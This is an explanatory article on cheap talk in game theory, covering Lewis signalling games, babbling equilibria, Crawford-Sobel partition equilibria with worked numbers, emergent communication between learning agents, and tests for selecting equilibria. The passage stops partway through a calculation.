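# Cheap talk and emergent communication: when costless messages carry information between self-interested agents

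## What cheap talk is and when a message carries information

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and can't be checked by the listener. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Most ordinary conversation is cheap talk, and so is much lobbying, expert advice and haggling. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) used the term as shorthand for "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication" among firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Computer scientists have since borrowed the term for the messages that software agents exchange while learning a task.

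People act on unchecked remarks all day and mostly do well by it, even though a speaker who lies in such messages faces no penalty and no risk of exposure. In game theory, whether it makes sense to listen depends on what the speaker would gain if the listener believed something false.

Each of the three properties is easiest to see where it fails. A job applicant who says "I'm a quick learner" is talking cheaply, but one who has spent four years on a hard degree has sent a costly message. A house buyer who mentions that she might go to 300,000 isn't bound to that price until she signs an offer. A young man's claim to be 21 is unverifiable until he shows his passport. People turn to costs, commitments and proof when talk fails because all three change what a listener can safely believe. In cheap talk, as Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, the messages available to the speaker do not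 depend on the facts, so a liar can say anything an honest person can.

Cheap talk can still affect outcomes. The words do not change anyone's payoff directly, but the listener's response to them does, and a speaker who misleads a listener into a bad decision may also suffer the consequences. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) attribute the more scathing dismissals of costless messages to a confusion between "cheap" and "inconsequential."

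### The smallest signalling game

The standard model has two players. The sender learns some fact, called the state, and chooses a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and acts. Both players' payoffs depend on the state and the act, but not on the message. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The receiver's beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule (the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence) after every message the sender uses.

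The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), wanted to explain how words could have conventional meanings without anyone having agreed on them. The first such agreement would already have needed a language. In his signalling game, the players start with no language. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) gives the simplest version, with two states, two signals, two acts, and one correct act for each state. Both players get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it does not. The sender and receiver each have four possible strategies. If the states are equally likely, simple arithmetic gives the expected payoff of every pairing, which is the same for both players.

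| Sender's strategy | Receiver: signal 1 → act 1, signal 2 → act 2 | Receiver: signal 1 → act 2, signal 2 → act 1 | Receiver: always act 1 | Receiver: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → signal 1, state 2 → signal 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| State 1 → signal 2, state 2 → signal 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always signal 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always signal 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

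In the top left cell, the act always matches the state, so both players earn 1. Since that is the most anyone can earn in this game, neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the pair is an equilibrium. Lewis called such a pair a signalling system. The other cell containing a 1 is the same system with the two signals swapped, and it works equally well.

The four cells at the bottom right are also equilibria. There the sender gives the same signal in both states and the receiver does the same thing whatever the signal, so they match half the time and earn ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Game theorists call this babbling. Neither player can do better by changing alone, because a receiver who starts responding to the signal learns nothing from it, and a sender who starts reporting the state is ignored. To get from 0.5 to 1, both players would have to change at once. The ten remaining cells are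 not equilibria, because in each at least one player could do better by switching alone.

A player who deviates alone from a signalling system does worse, whereas one who deviates alone from babbling loses nothing. The babbling equilibrium persists here only because no player can do better by deviating alone.

The table also shows that a message carries information when it changes the probabilities the receiver gives to the states. Before any signal arrives, the receiver gives each state a probability of one half. In a signalling system the signal changes one probability to 1 and the other to 0, while under babbling both stay at one half. A high score alone does not show that the signals carry information. If one state held nine times in ten, a receiver who ignored every signal and always chose the right act for that state would score 0.9, and a perfect code would add only 0.1.

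### Meaning as use

Lewis's best-known illustration is Paul Revere's ride, which Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, retell from Longfellow's poem. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Revere prepares the matching defence. The reverse code would have worked just as well, as long as both men used it. In this game, a single lantern gets its meaning from when the sexton hangs it and what Revere does on seeing it, not from any resemblance to a land attack.

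Lepore and Stone point out that this is a thin notion of meaning. One lantern could be a report ("they are coming by land") or an order ("defend the land side"), and the payoffs are the same either way. Whether the idea extends to human language is also disputed. *Convention for One*, a 2026 note, calls Lewis's account arguably still the received view in philosophy, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) records that Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson think convention does not help explain language at all. The account holds up well for signals as simple as lanterns. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had people play the game in small groups, and the groups quickly settled on their own conventions.

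Lewis held that a person can use a language while breaking its conventions. His example is a man who lies in Welsh. Nobody in the lantern game has a reason to lie. Lewis built his theory for situations in which the parties' interests mostly coincide. When their interests diverge, the sender may well profit from breaking the code.

### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

Babbling is not a quirk of Lewis's game. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, whatever the payoffs, and the argument is short.

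Suppose the sender picks messages independently of the state, say by tossing a coin. By Bayes' rule, no message changes the receiver's beliefs, so the receiver's best act is the same after every message as it was before. (We assume the receiver also ignores any message the sender never uses.) Since every message leads to the same act and messages are costless, the sender gains nothing by choosing them differently, and the two strategies form an equilibrium.

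The argument uses all three defining properties. If one message cost more than another, the sender would no longer be indifferent between them and would stop using the costlier one. If a message could be sent only when a particular fact was true, as with the passport, a sensible receiver could not treat it as uninformative. And if a message bound the sender to a course of action, it would change the receiver's prospects even if it revealed nothing.

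### When the sender would rather lie

Babbling is always possible, but whether anything better is possible depends on the payoffs. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. The Rayco Corporation thinks the two are equally likely and must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. Here are two versions of the example, with Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second.

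| Sally's ability and job | Sally wants the job that suits her | Sally always wants the demanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High, demanding | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| High, undemanding | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Low, demanding | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Low, undemanding | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

In the left-hand version, Sally tells Rayco the truth and Rayco believes her. If she lied, she would get the wrong job and a payoff of 0. On average, she earns 1.5 and Rayco earns 2. If Rayco ignored her, it would always offer the undemanding job, which is the better choice when both states are equally likely, and the averages would fall to 0.5 for Sally and 1.5 for Rayco. Common interest means that both sides rank the outcomes the same way in each state, so their payoffs can differ, as they do here.

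In the right-hand version, the only change is that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job. She would therefore say whatever would get a high-ability Sally that job, so Rayco learns nothing from what Sally says and offers everyone the undemanding job. A high-ability Sally then gets 0 instead of the 2 she would get if Rayco knew her ability, and Rayco is worse off too.

According to Wolitzky's general test, if the receiver has a single best act for each state, a fully honest equilibrium exists exactly when the sender, in every state, likes the act that follows from the truth at least as much as the act that would follow from any false report. This condition holds when the sender and receiver have the same interests. At the other extreme, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling. Many cases fall between these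 extremes, and in them a sender who wants to exaggerate a little can often still tell the receiver roughly what the state is.

The same test of motives applies to talk about plans. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by slacking, whatever the other does, so the promise "I'll work hard if you will" carries no information. As Farrell and Rabin observe, the speaker wants the other player to work hard either way, and has no reason to keep the promise even if the other player believes it.

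### Agents that learn

Players can also arrive at a strategy without reasoning. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes how Skyrms recast Lewis's game with natural selection, or simple forms of learning, in place of rational choice. Experiments with software agents mostly use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score.

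The score is called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, usually a probability for each available action in each situation. In Lewis's game, the sender's policy gives the probability of each signal in each state, and the receiver's policy gives the probability of each act after each signal. The agent also needs some exploration, which means sometimes trying actions other than the one it currently favours. Without exploration, it could settle on the first action that works passably and never find out whether another works better.

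Tabular Q-learning is the simplest method to follow by hand. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of situation and action, and the entry estimates the reward that the action will bring. After each round it nudges the entry it used towards what it received:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward − old estimate)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.1. (In games with several turns the estimated value of the next position enters as well.) In Lewis's game each agent's table has four entries. Say they all start at 0, and in the first round the state is 1, the sender happens to give signal 2 and the receiver happens to choose act 1. Both get 1. The sender's entry for signal 2 in state 1 rises to 0.1, and so does the receiver's entry for act 1 after signal 2. The next time state 1 comes up, both agents will favour the same choices, and a second success lifts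 the entries to 0.19. An accident has started to become a code.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of estimates and adjust the policy itself. The commonest in this field is REINFORCE, which Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, explain as raising the weight of actions that brought a positive reward and lowering it otherwise. In symbols, with w for the adjustable numbers in the policy π,

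w ← w + η (R − R̄) ∇ log π(action | situation)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. R̄ is a running average of past rewards, so an action becomes more likely only if its reward was above that average. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks this way and encouraged exploration by adding a small bonus for policies that spread their choices widely.

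In independent training, each agent updates its own policy from its own reward. It has no access to the other agent's internal workings and treats that agent as part of its environment, which therefore changes as the other agent learns. Lazaridou and Baroni contrast this with systems in which the learning signal passes directly through the channel from one network to the other, in effect making the pair a single large network. Researchers use the term "emergent communication" for a code that develops during training from symbols that had no meaning at the start. At first the sender is babbling, if only because it has not yet learned to do anything else.

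What the agents learn to do with the channel depends on what earns them reward. Cao and colleagues use a formula that they credit to earlier work by Peysakhovich and Lerer. For agent A,

R = αR_A + βR_B

where R_A and R_B are the two agents' own payoffs. A self-interested agent has α = 1 and β = 0, so that only its own payoff counts. A prosocial agent has α = β = 1 and learns from the sum. For agent B the roles of α and β are reversed.

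In Lewis's game the choice of reward scheme makes no real difference, since rewarding both players with the sum only doubles a payoff they already share. Where interests conflict, it changes the game. In the version where Sally always wants the demanding job, a low-ability Sally rewarded with the sum gets 2 + 0 = 2 from the demanding job and 1 + 3 = 4 from the undemanding one, so she has a reason to tell the truth. Two prosocial agents always have a common interest, because they receive the same reward. They can still babble, though. A prosocial Rayco that hears only noise will give everyone the demanding job, which brings 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for the undemanding one. If Rayco ignores her messages, a prosocial Sally gains nothing by making them informative.

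## How much a biased sender can credibly say

Sally wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, so nothing she said about her ability could inform Rayco. Most advisers have interests closer to their listener's. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, describes a sales agent who forecasts next year's demand in his territory for a manager who will use the forecast to set his quota. The agent would like a quota slightly below the one the manager would choose, because it would make his results look better, but not far below, because an agent with a tiny quota looks expendable in a layoff. He therefore has reason to understate demand, but only slightly.

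Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that talk has different effects when interests are shared than when they are opposed. Wolitzky traces the standard model of advice to curiosity about the cases in between. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a sender who partly shares the receiver's interests reveals only which of several intervals contains the state, in what economists call a partition equilibrium. The simplest version of the model needs only school algebra and gives exact figures for how much information gets through.

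### The uniform-quadratic game

The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver's act is also a number, y, and each player wants to keep a loss small:

receiver's loss = (y − θ)²

sender's loss = (y − θ − b)²

The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it higher by b, the bias. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action and that player's target, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Both players know b, so only the state is private information. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case, and according to Kartik it is the most common form of the model in applied work. The sales agent's bias points down rather than up, but reversing the scale makes the two problems identical.

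To minimise the expected squared error, the receiver should choose the probability-weighted average of the states that are still possible. If the message reveals only that the state lies in some interval, that average is the interval's midpoint. If the message reveals nothing, it is 0.5.

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the receiver believes every report. Let b be 0.12 and the true state 0.40, so that the sender wants an action of 0.52. An honest report leads to an action of 0.40 and gives the sender a loss of 0.12² = 0.0144. A report of 0.52 leads to the action the sender wants, so the loss is zero.

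A receiver who expects this could subtract 0.12 from every report. The sender would then report 0.64, which the receiver would reduce to 0.52. If the receiver subtracted 0.24, the sender would add 0.36. Each correction gives the sender a reason to exaggerate more.

A different code wouldn't help. Suppose each state has its own message, which could even be the name of a football team, as Mark Dean remarks in his 2017 lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. A receiver who understands the code chooses y = θ, so a sender who sees 0.40 gains by sending the message for 0.52. The same argument works for any bias above 0, because the message for some slightly higher state is always more attractive to the sender than the message for the true one.

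The argument requires a state that can vary by tiny amounts. In an example of Wolitzky's, the only possible states are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, honesty fails because a sender in state 0 who claims to be in state 1/4 misses the ideal action by 1/16, while telling the truth would miss it by 3/16. But if the bias is below 1/8, even the smallest lie overshoots by more than the truth falls short, so full honesty is an equilibrium. When the state is continuous, coarse messages can provide some of the same protection against lying.

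### Why the messages are intervals

A sender who can say only "low" or "high" cannot ask for an action slightly higher than the one "low" brings. Saying "high" might bring an action far above what the sender wants.

Every equilibrium of the model has this structure. Wolitzky's proof starts from any two actions that the sender's messages can bring about. The sender prefers whichever is closer to θ + b. Since θ + b rises with θ, the sender prefers the lower action in states below a single cutoff and the higher action in states above it. The states that lead to any given action therefore form an unbroken interval. Two messages that lead to the same action count as one.

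There can be only finitely many intervals. At the cutoff between two neighboring intervals, the sender finds the two resulting actions equally good, so the sender's ideal action lies between them. The cutoff state also lies between them, because the lower action is an average of states below the cutoff and the higher action is an average of states above it. The ideal action and the cutoff state are b apart, so the two actions must be at least b apart. When b is 0.12, at most nine actions spaced this way fit between 0 and 1, though the true limit is much lower.

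### The 4b step

We can find that limit by looking at a boundary t between an interval of length ℓ below it and one of length ℓ′ above it. A sender whose state is exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages. If that sender strictly preferred the upper message, so would a sender whose state was slightly below t, and the boundary would not hold.

The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, so the two actions are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. The sender's ideal is t + b. Setting the two distances equal gives

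ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b

and therefore

ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it, so the receiver learns more from a low message than from a high one. A sender who wants a higher action can be quite exact when admitting a low state, but a high claim has to cover a wide range. The pattern reverses when the bias is in the other direction. In Dean's version, the receiver wants the higher action, and each interval is shorter than the last by four times the bias. The sales agent in Kartik's example could be fairly precise about strong demand but only vague about weak demand.

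Now suppose there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ. The others have lengths ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on up to ℓ + 4b(N − 1). Together they must fill the range from 0 to 1:

Nℓ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

so that

ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

The first interval must have a positive length. An equilibrium with N intervals therefore exists exactly when

2bN(N − 1) < 1

We only need to check neighbouring messages. A sender who doesn't want to move up one interval won't want to move up two, because the receiver's action would be even further from the sender's ideal. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) follows the same steps and puts the i-th boundary at i/N + 2b·i(i − N). The first term spaces the boundaries evenly. The second is negative for every boundary between 0 and 1, so it shifts them all towards 0.

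Because N(N − 1) grows roughly with the square of N, cutting the bias to a quarter of its value only about doubles the number of intervals, so the sender can communicate fine detail only when its interests are very close to the receiver's.

### A bias of 0.12

With b = 0.12, three intervals are impossible because 2 × 0.12 × 3 × 2 = 1.44, which is more than 1. Two are possible because 2 × 0.12 × 2 × 1 = 0.48, which is less than 1. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the boundary is at 0.26. The second has length 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74. The receiver answers "low" with 0.13 and "high" with 0.63.

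A sender at the boundary, 0.26, wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from each of the receiver's two actions, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender who sees 0.20 wants 0.32 and says "low", since 0.13 is the closer action. One who sees 0.30 wants 0.42 and says "high", despite knowing that the receiver will choose 0.63. Nobody lies in this equilibrium, since "high" means "above 0.26" and the receiver understands it that way.

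The sender who sees 0.20 won't necessarily gain by insisting on having seen 0.32. As Kartik notes, the receiver can interpret any unexpected message in the same way as one of the usual ones.

To find the expected losses, note that the squared distance between a random point in an interval of length ℓ and its midpoint averages ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval adds ℓ³/12 to the receiver's expected loss. The total is

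(0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 = (0.0176 + 0.4052)/12 = 0.0352

Under babbling there is in effect one interval of length 1, so the receiver's loss is 1/12 (0.0833). A single message from a biased sender cuts this by more than half.

For the sender, multiply out the square:

(y − θ − b)² = (y − θ)² − 2b(y − θ) + b²

The receiver always chooses the average of the possible states, so y − θ averages zero and the middle term disappears. The sender's expected loss therefore exceeds the receiver's by b², which is 0.0144 here.

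| When b = 0.12 | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |
| Two intervals | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Sender tells all and receiver believes it | 0 | 0.0144 |

The bottom row isn't an equilibrium. It is what the players would get if the receiver could safely take the sender's word.

### The sender also pays for distrust

The sender loses as well as the receiver. Its average loss is more than three times what it would be if the receiver could trust every report. The difference, 0.0352, is the loss from the receiver's imprecision, and each player bears all of it.

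The sender gets nothing in exchange. The middle term vanishes, so exaggeration can't raise the average action. In the two-interval equilibrium that average is 0.26 × 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.63 = 0.5, the same as under babbling or complete honesty. The receiver knows b and allows for it, so the sender's freedom to exaggerate only makes the messages vaguer.

Before learning the state, the sender would sign a contract to report it exactly. But after seeing a state of 0.40, the same sender would rather report 0.52. Cheap talk has no such contract, so the receiver has to account for the sender's incentive to misreport after seeing the state.

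These are averages, and individual states can go the other way. A sender who sees 0.51 wants 0.63 and gets exactly that, which is better for the sender than having the receiver know the truth. The same holds for states below 0.13 and between 0.39 and 0.63, or 37% of the time. Between 0.195 and 0.445, a quarter of all cases, the sender would do better if the receiver weren't listening, because the babbling action of 0.5 is closer to the sender's ideal than the action the receiver actually takes. Larger misses in other states outweigh these gains, so on average the sender prefers two intervals to babbling and full trust to either.

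### From near-agreement to silence

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculated the most informative equilibrium for several biases as a benchmark for language models' advice. The first four rows below use their values, and the last follows from the same formulas.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sender's loss under full trust |
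|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

Adding up the cubes of the interval lengths gives a general formula:

receiver's expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

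The first term is the loss from N equal intervals. The second is the extra loss from the unequal lengths that the bias causes. When b is 0.12 and N is 2, the terms are 0.0208 and 0.0144.

The formula also shows that going from N intervals to N + 1 lowers the loss exactly when 2bN(N + 1) is below 1, which is also the condition for the finer equilibrium to exist. So both players do best on average in the equilibrium with the most intervals. They may not end up in it, though, because babbling and all the coarser partitions are equilibria too.

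Two intervals require 4b < 1, so when b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling. When b = 1/4, a sender in the lowest state, θ = 0, has an ideal action of 0.25. The receiver would choose 0 if the sender revealed the state and 0.5 if the message were uninformative, and both are 0.25 from the ideal. With any larger bias, the sender prefers 0.5. No message can then credibly signal a low state, because even a sender in the lowest state would rather not reveal it.

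At b = 1/4 the sender can convey no information, even though the players' interests still partly align. Both want a higher action when the state is higher, and each would gain 0.0833 on average if the receiver could rely on the sender's word. Communication loses its value gradually as b approaches 1/4. At b = 0.24 the "low" interval is only 0.02 long, and the receiver's expected loss is 0.078, compared with 0.0833 without communication, so the last informative equilibria provide little benefit.

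The same inequality gives a threshold for every number of intervals. As *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) restates the result, the best equilibrium has N intervals when b is at least 1/(2N(N + 1)) and less than 1/(2N(N − 1)). The paper applies this to conversations in front of witnesses. In its model, an audience increases the speaker's effective bias, which reduces the number of intervals and makes the message less explicit.

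### The limit of common interest

At b = 0 the bound holds for every N, and full honesty is an equilibrium. Any positive bias destroys that equilibrium, but when the bias is small, much of the information can still get through. As b shrinks, the number of intervals grows and the losses fall towards zero. For small biases, the formula above gives the receiver a loss of about b/3.

The sender's loss under full trust is b², which shrinks much faster than b/3 as b falls. At b = 0.01, the sender loses 0.0034 on average, 34 times the 0.0001 it would lose under full trust. When two parties nearly agree, almost all of the sender's loss comes from the receiver's inability to rely on what the sender says, rather than from the disagreement itself.

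### Strictly opposed interests

The sender's expected loss always equals the receiver's plus b², so however large the bias b is, the sender would, on average, like the receiver to be better informed. Raising b therefore never turns the players into strict opponents. That would require a different game, in which the sender wants (y − θ)² to be as large as possible.

Talk can't change the players' average payoffs in that game because whatever one player gains, the other loses. The receiver can ignore all messages, so in equilibrium the receiver does at least as well as under babbling. If the receiver did better than that, the sender would gain by switching to random messages, against which the receiver can do no better than under babbling. Both players therefore get exactly their babbling payoffs.

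Wolitzky cautions that this result depends on one player's gain being exactly the other's loss. It doesn't carry over to players who merely rank the actions in opposite orders.

Communication helps nobody when the sender's bias is large or when the sender and receiver have strictly opposed interests. With a large bias, both would still benefit from a way to make honesty believable, but a strict opponent would refuse one.

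### Which results need the uniform-quadratic form

Crawford and Sobel proved their main theorem for a much wider class of games. The state can follow any smooth distribution on the range from 0 to 1. Each player must have a single best action in each state, with losses that grow at an increasing rate on either side of it, and both must want higher actions in higher states. The sender's best action must also stay above the receiver's in every state. Under those conditions:

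- full honesty is impossible;
- every equilibrium divides the states into finitely many intervals;
- a sender at a boundary is indifferent between the two neighbouring messages;
- there is some largest number of intervals, and an equilibrium exists for every number from one up to it.

The proof of the last of these needs to show that whenever there is an equilibrium with N intervals, there is also one with N − 1. Wolitzky notes that Crawford and Sobel's original argument contains an error, and he credits Kandori and Kono with the repair. He dates their work to 2019, and it appeared as a corrigendum in 2021. The theorem still holds. The uniform-quadratic case does not depend on the faulty step, because if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1 for some N, it is below 1 for every smaller N as well.

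Crawford and Sobel needed "further assumptions" to show that the equilibrium with the most intervals is best for both players before the sender learns the state, and that the receiver does better in it when the two sides' preferences are closer. Sobel's 2007 lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, give a standard condition, called Condition M, that is enough for these results. A partition can be built from the left by choosing the first boundary and letting the indifference rule fix all the others. Condition M holds if moving the first boundary to the right always moves every later boundary to the right too. Under this condition, there is exactly one equilibrium for each possible number of intervals, and a larger bias never allows more intervals.

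In the uniform-quadratic game, the i-th boundary is i times the first boundary plus 2b·i(i − 1), so Condition M holds. In other games it has to be checked. Krishna and Morgan's *Cheap Talk* entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2018) sums up the usual lesson as "The more biased the expert is, the noisier the information." This fits the standard examples, but the general theorem about intervals doesn't establish it without a condition like M.

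The rule that the sender's average loss exceeds the receiver's by b² assumes quadratic losses and a constant bias. It holds for any distribution, not just a uniform one, because the receiver's errors always average out to zero. So under these assumptions, the two players rank the equilibria in the same order.

The 4b step, the bound, the cutoff at 1/4 and all the numbers in the tables apply only to the uniform-quadratic case. Wolitzky's four-state example shows how much the distribution can matter. The bias is 3/16, and the sender says only whether the state is in the lower pair (0 or 1/4) or the upper pair (1/2 or 3/4). If all four states are equally likely, the receiver answers with 1/8 or 5/8. A sender in state 1/4 wants 7/16, which is closer to 5/8, so this sender would misreport and the equilibrium fails. If preferences and bias stay the same but 1/4 and 3/4 are much more common than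 0 and 1/2, the two answers move up close to 1/4 and 3/4. The lower answer is then closer to 7/16, so the sender tells the truth.

The limit on the number of messages also assumes that the bias points in one direction throughout. A critic, for example, may want good films to get more stars than her editor would give them and bad films to get fewer, so the two agree somewhere in the middle. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), which studies schemes for shifting electricity use, compares the two kinds of bias. If the sender leans the same way in every state, only finitely many messages can carry distinct information. If the bias changes sign within the range and the sender's ideal is the more extreme one at both ends, as with the critic, there is an equilibrium with infinitely many messages. The difference in width between neighbouring intervals depends on the bias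 nearby, so intervals can be arbitrarily narrow near the point of agreement.

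## Why one game has several equilibria and what a shared language adds

With a bias of 0.12, the game has both a two-interval equilibrium and a babbling equilibrium, so we can't tell whether the receiver will learn anything just by predicting that the players will reach an equilibrium. Informative talk is possible but not guaranteed even when incentives are aligned, as when Sally wants exactly the job that suits her.

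### Different words and different information

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, distinguish three reasons why these games have so many equilibria. Some equilibria differ only in how the receiver would react to messages that nobody sends. Others differ only in vocabulary. A white house is "blanche" in Paris and "biały" in Warsaw, but listeners in both cities learn the same thing. Equilibria can also differ in how much the receiver learns, and only this difference affects payoffs.

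The usual choice is the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both players do best in it on average. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find this compelling. The average is taken before the sender learns the state, but the sender speaks afterwards. At b = 0.12, the sender would be better off with babbling in a quarter of all states.

Another standard method discards equilibria that depend on the receiver drawing an implausible conclusion from a message that no sender would send in that equilibrium. In cheap talk, this method rules out nothing by itself. Messages don't directly affect payoffs, so a babbling sender can pick at random from every message in the language, and the receiver never sees an unexpected one.

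### Starting from the literal meaning

Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium "absurd" when Sally and Rayco share a language and both want her placed well. They argue that people don't believe everything they hear, but start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Rayco skips both steps if it treats "my ability is high" as noise.

A small example from Gordon and colleagues shows how a shared language can lead players to a signalling system. Take Lewis's game with a low and a high state and the messages "low" and "high", and suppose that the sender never swaps the two words and the receiver never reads them as swapped. A sender who reports the state then gets 1 if the receiver listens and 0.5 if not, while every other remaining strategy gets 0.5 whatever the receiver does. The same reasoning applies to the receiver's choice to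 listen, so players who discard strategies that never do better and sometimes do worse end up with honest reporting and listening.

Both steps are necessary. Babbling is still an equilibrium after the backward strategies are removed. If they stay in the game, honest reporting isn't safe, because a receiver who read the words backwards would choose the wrong act every time.

### Farrell's credible neologisms

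Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, turned literal meaning into a test. Suppose the players are in some equilibrium and the sender says something unexpected in plain language, such as "the state is in the set X". Farrell calls such a message a neologism. Because the players share a language, the receiver understands the statement and has to decide only whether to believe it.

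To decide whether to believe the statement, the receiver works out who would gain from being believed. The statement is credible if every sender whose state is in X would do better than in the equilibrium, and no other sender would. An equilibrium is "neologism-proof" if no credible neologism exists.

Babbling fails in the version of Sally's game where she wants the job that suits her. Under babbling, Rayco gives everyone the undemanding job, so Sally gets 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. If Rayco believed the claim "my ability is high", these payoffs would become 2 and 0. Only a high-ability Sally gains from the claim, so Rayco should believe it. When Sally always wants the demanding job, a low-ability Sally would also gain from the claim, getting 2 instead of 1, so the claim isn't credible and babbling survives.

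The test doesn't always favour the more informative equilibrium. In another example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for either task or pay more to make her a manager who chooses between them. Sally's payoff is listed first.

| Efficient task | Hired for task 1 | Hired for task 2 | Hired as manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 2, 5 | 1, −2 | 3, 3 |
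| Task 2 | 1, −2 | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

In one equilibrium, Sally reveals the efficient task and gets 2. If she kept quiet and Rayco thought the tasks equally likely, it would make her a manager and she would get 3, because Rayco gets 3 from making her a manager and an average of 1.5 from hiring her for either task. The revealing equilibrium therefore holds only if Rayco interprets every possible remark, even "I refuse to tell you", as naming one of the two tasks. Farrell and Rabin find that ludicrous. "I won't say" is a credible neologism here because Sally gains from it in both states, so only the uninformative equilibrium passes the credible-neologism test.

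Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, tested this in the laboratory. People played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and the credibility of the neologism predicted how senders departed from an equilibrium. In other sessions, the players started without a common language. New messages could still acquire a meaning that disrupted a fully revealing equilibrium, but this happened less often when the equilibrium was neologism-proof.

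### No incentive to separate

Chen and colleagues propose a less demanding test, called "no incentive to separate", which applies only to the sender in the lowest state. An equilibrium passes if this sender likes its outcome at least as much as the outcome if the receiver knew the state. The intuition, as Wolitzky explains it, is that a sender who is biased upwards should be able to admit credibly that the state is the lowest.

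In the uniform-quadratic game, the sender in state 0 wants an action of b. A confession would bring 0, which misses by b. The equilibrium action is ℓ/2, where ℓ is the length of the first interval, and it misses by no more than b if ℓ is at most 4b. Putting in the formula for ℓ gives

(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N ≤ 4b

which simplifies to

2bN(N + 1) ≥ 1

This condition holds exactly when N + 1 intervals are impossible, so only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. Chen and colleagues prove the same for every game of Crawford and Sobel's type that satisfies Condition M. Without Condition M, several equilibria may pass, but at least one always does.

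Their formal defence of the test starts from slightly different games. In one, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes every message literally. In another, lying has a small cost. As these chances and the cost shrink to zero, equilibria in which the sender sends higher messages in higher states approach equilibria that pass the test. The argument uses both this restriction on messages and the small degree of honesty, and according to Wolitzky, it isn't clear how much either would achieve alone.

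The test also follows if the sender can prove that the state is no higher than its true value. In Chen and colleagues' example, a committee wants the public to think it deliberated for longer than it did. Its members can stay behind closed doors after they finish, so the time of the announcement establishes only an upper limit on how long they deliberated.

### Both tests at a bias of 0.12

Under babbling, the receiver chooses 0.5. The sender in state 0 wants 0.12, so that choice misses by 0.38. If the sender revealed the state, the receiver would choose 0, which misses by only 0.12. Babbling therefore fails the "no incentive to separate" test. In the two-interval equilibrium, the receiver chooses 0.13 for the same sender, which misses by 0.01, so the sender has no incentive to reveal the state.

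Farrell's test also has to consider claims about high states. Suppose the sender says "the state is above t" and the receiver believes it. The receiver then chooses (1 + t)/2. For the claim to be credible, a sender exactly at t must be indifferent between this action and the 0.63 that "high" already brings, so the sender's ideal must lie halfway between them:

t + 0.12 = ½ × (0.63 + (1 + t)/2)

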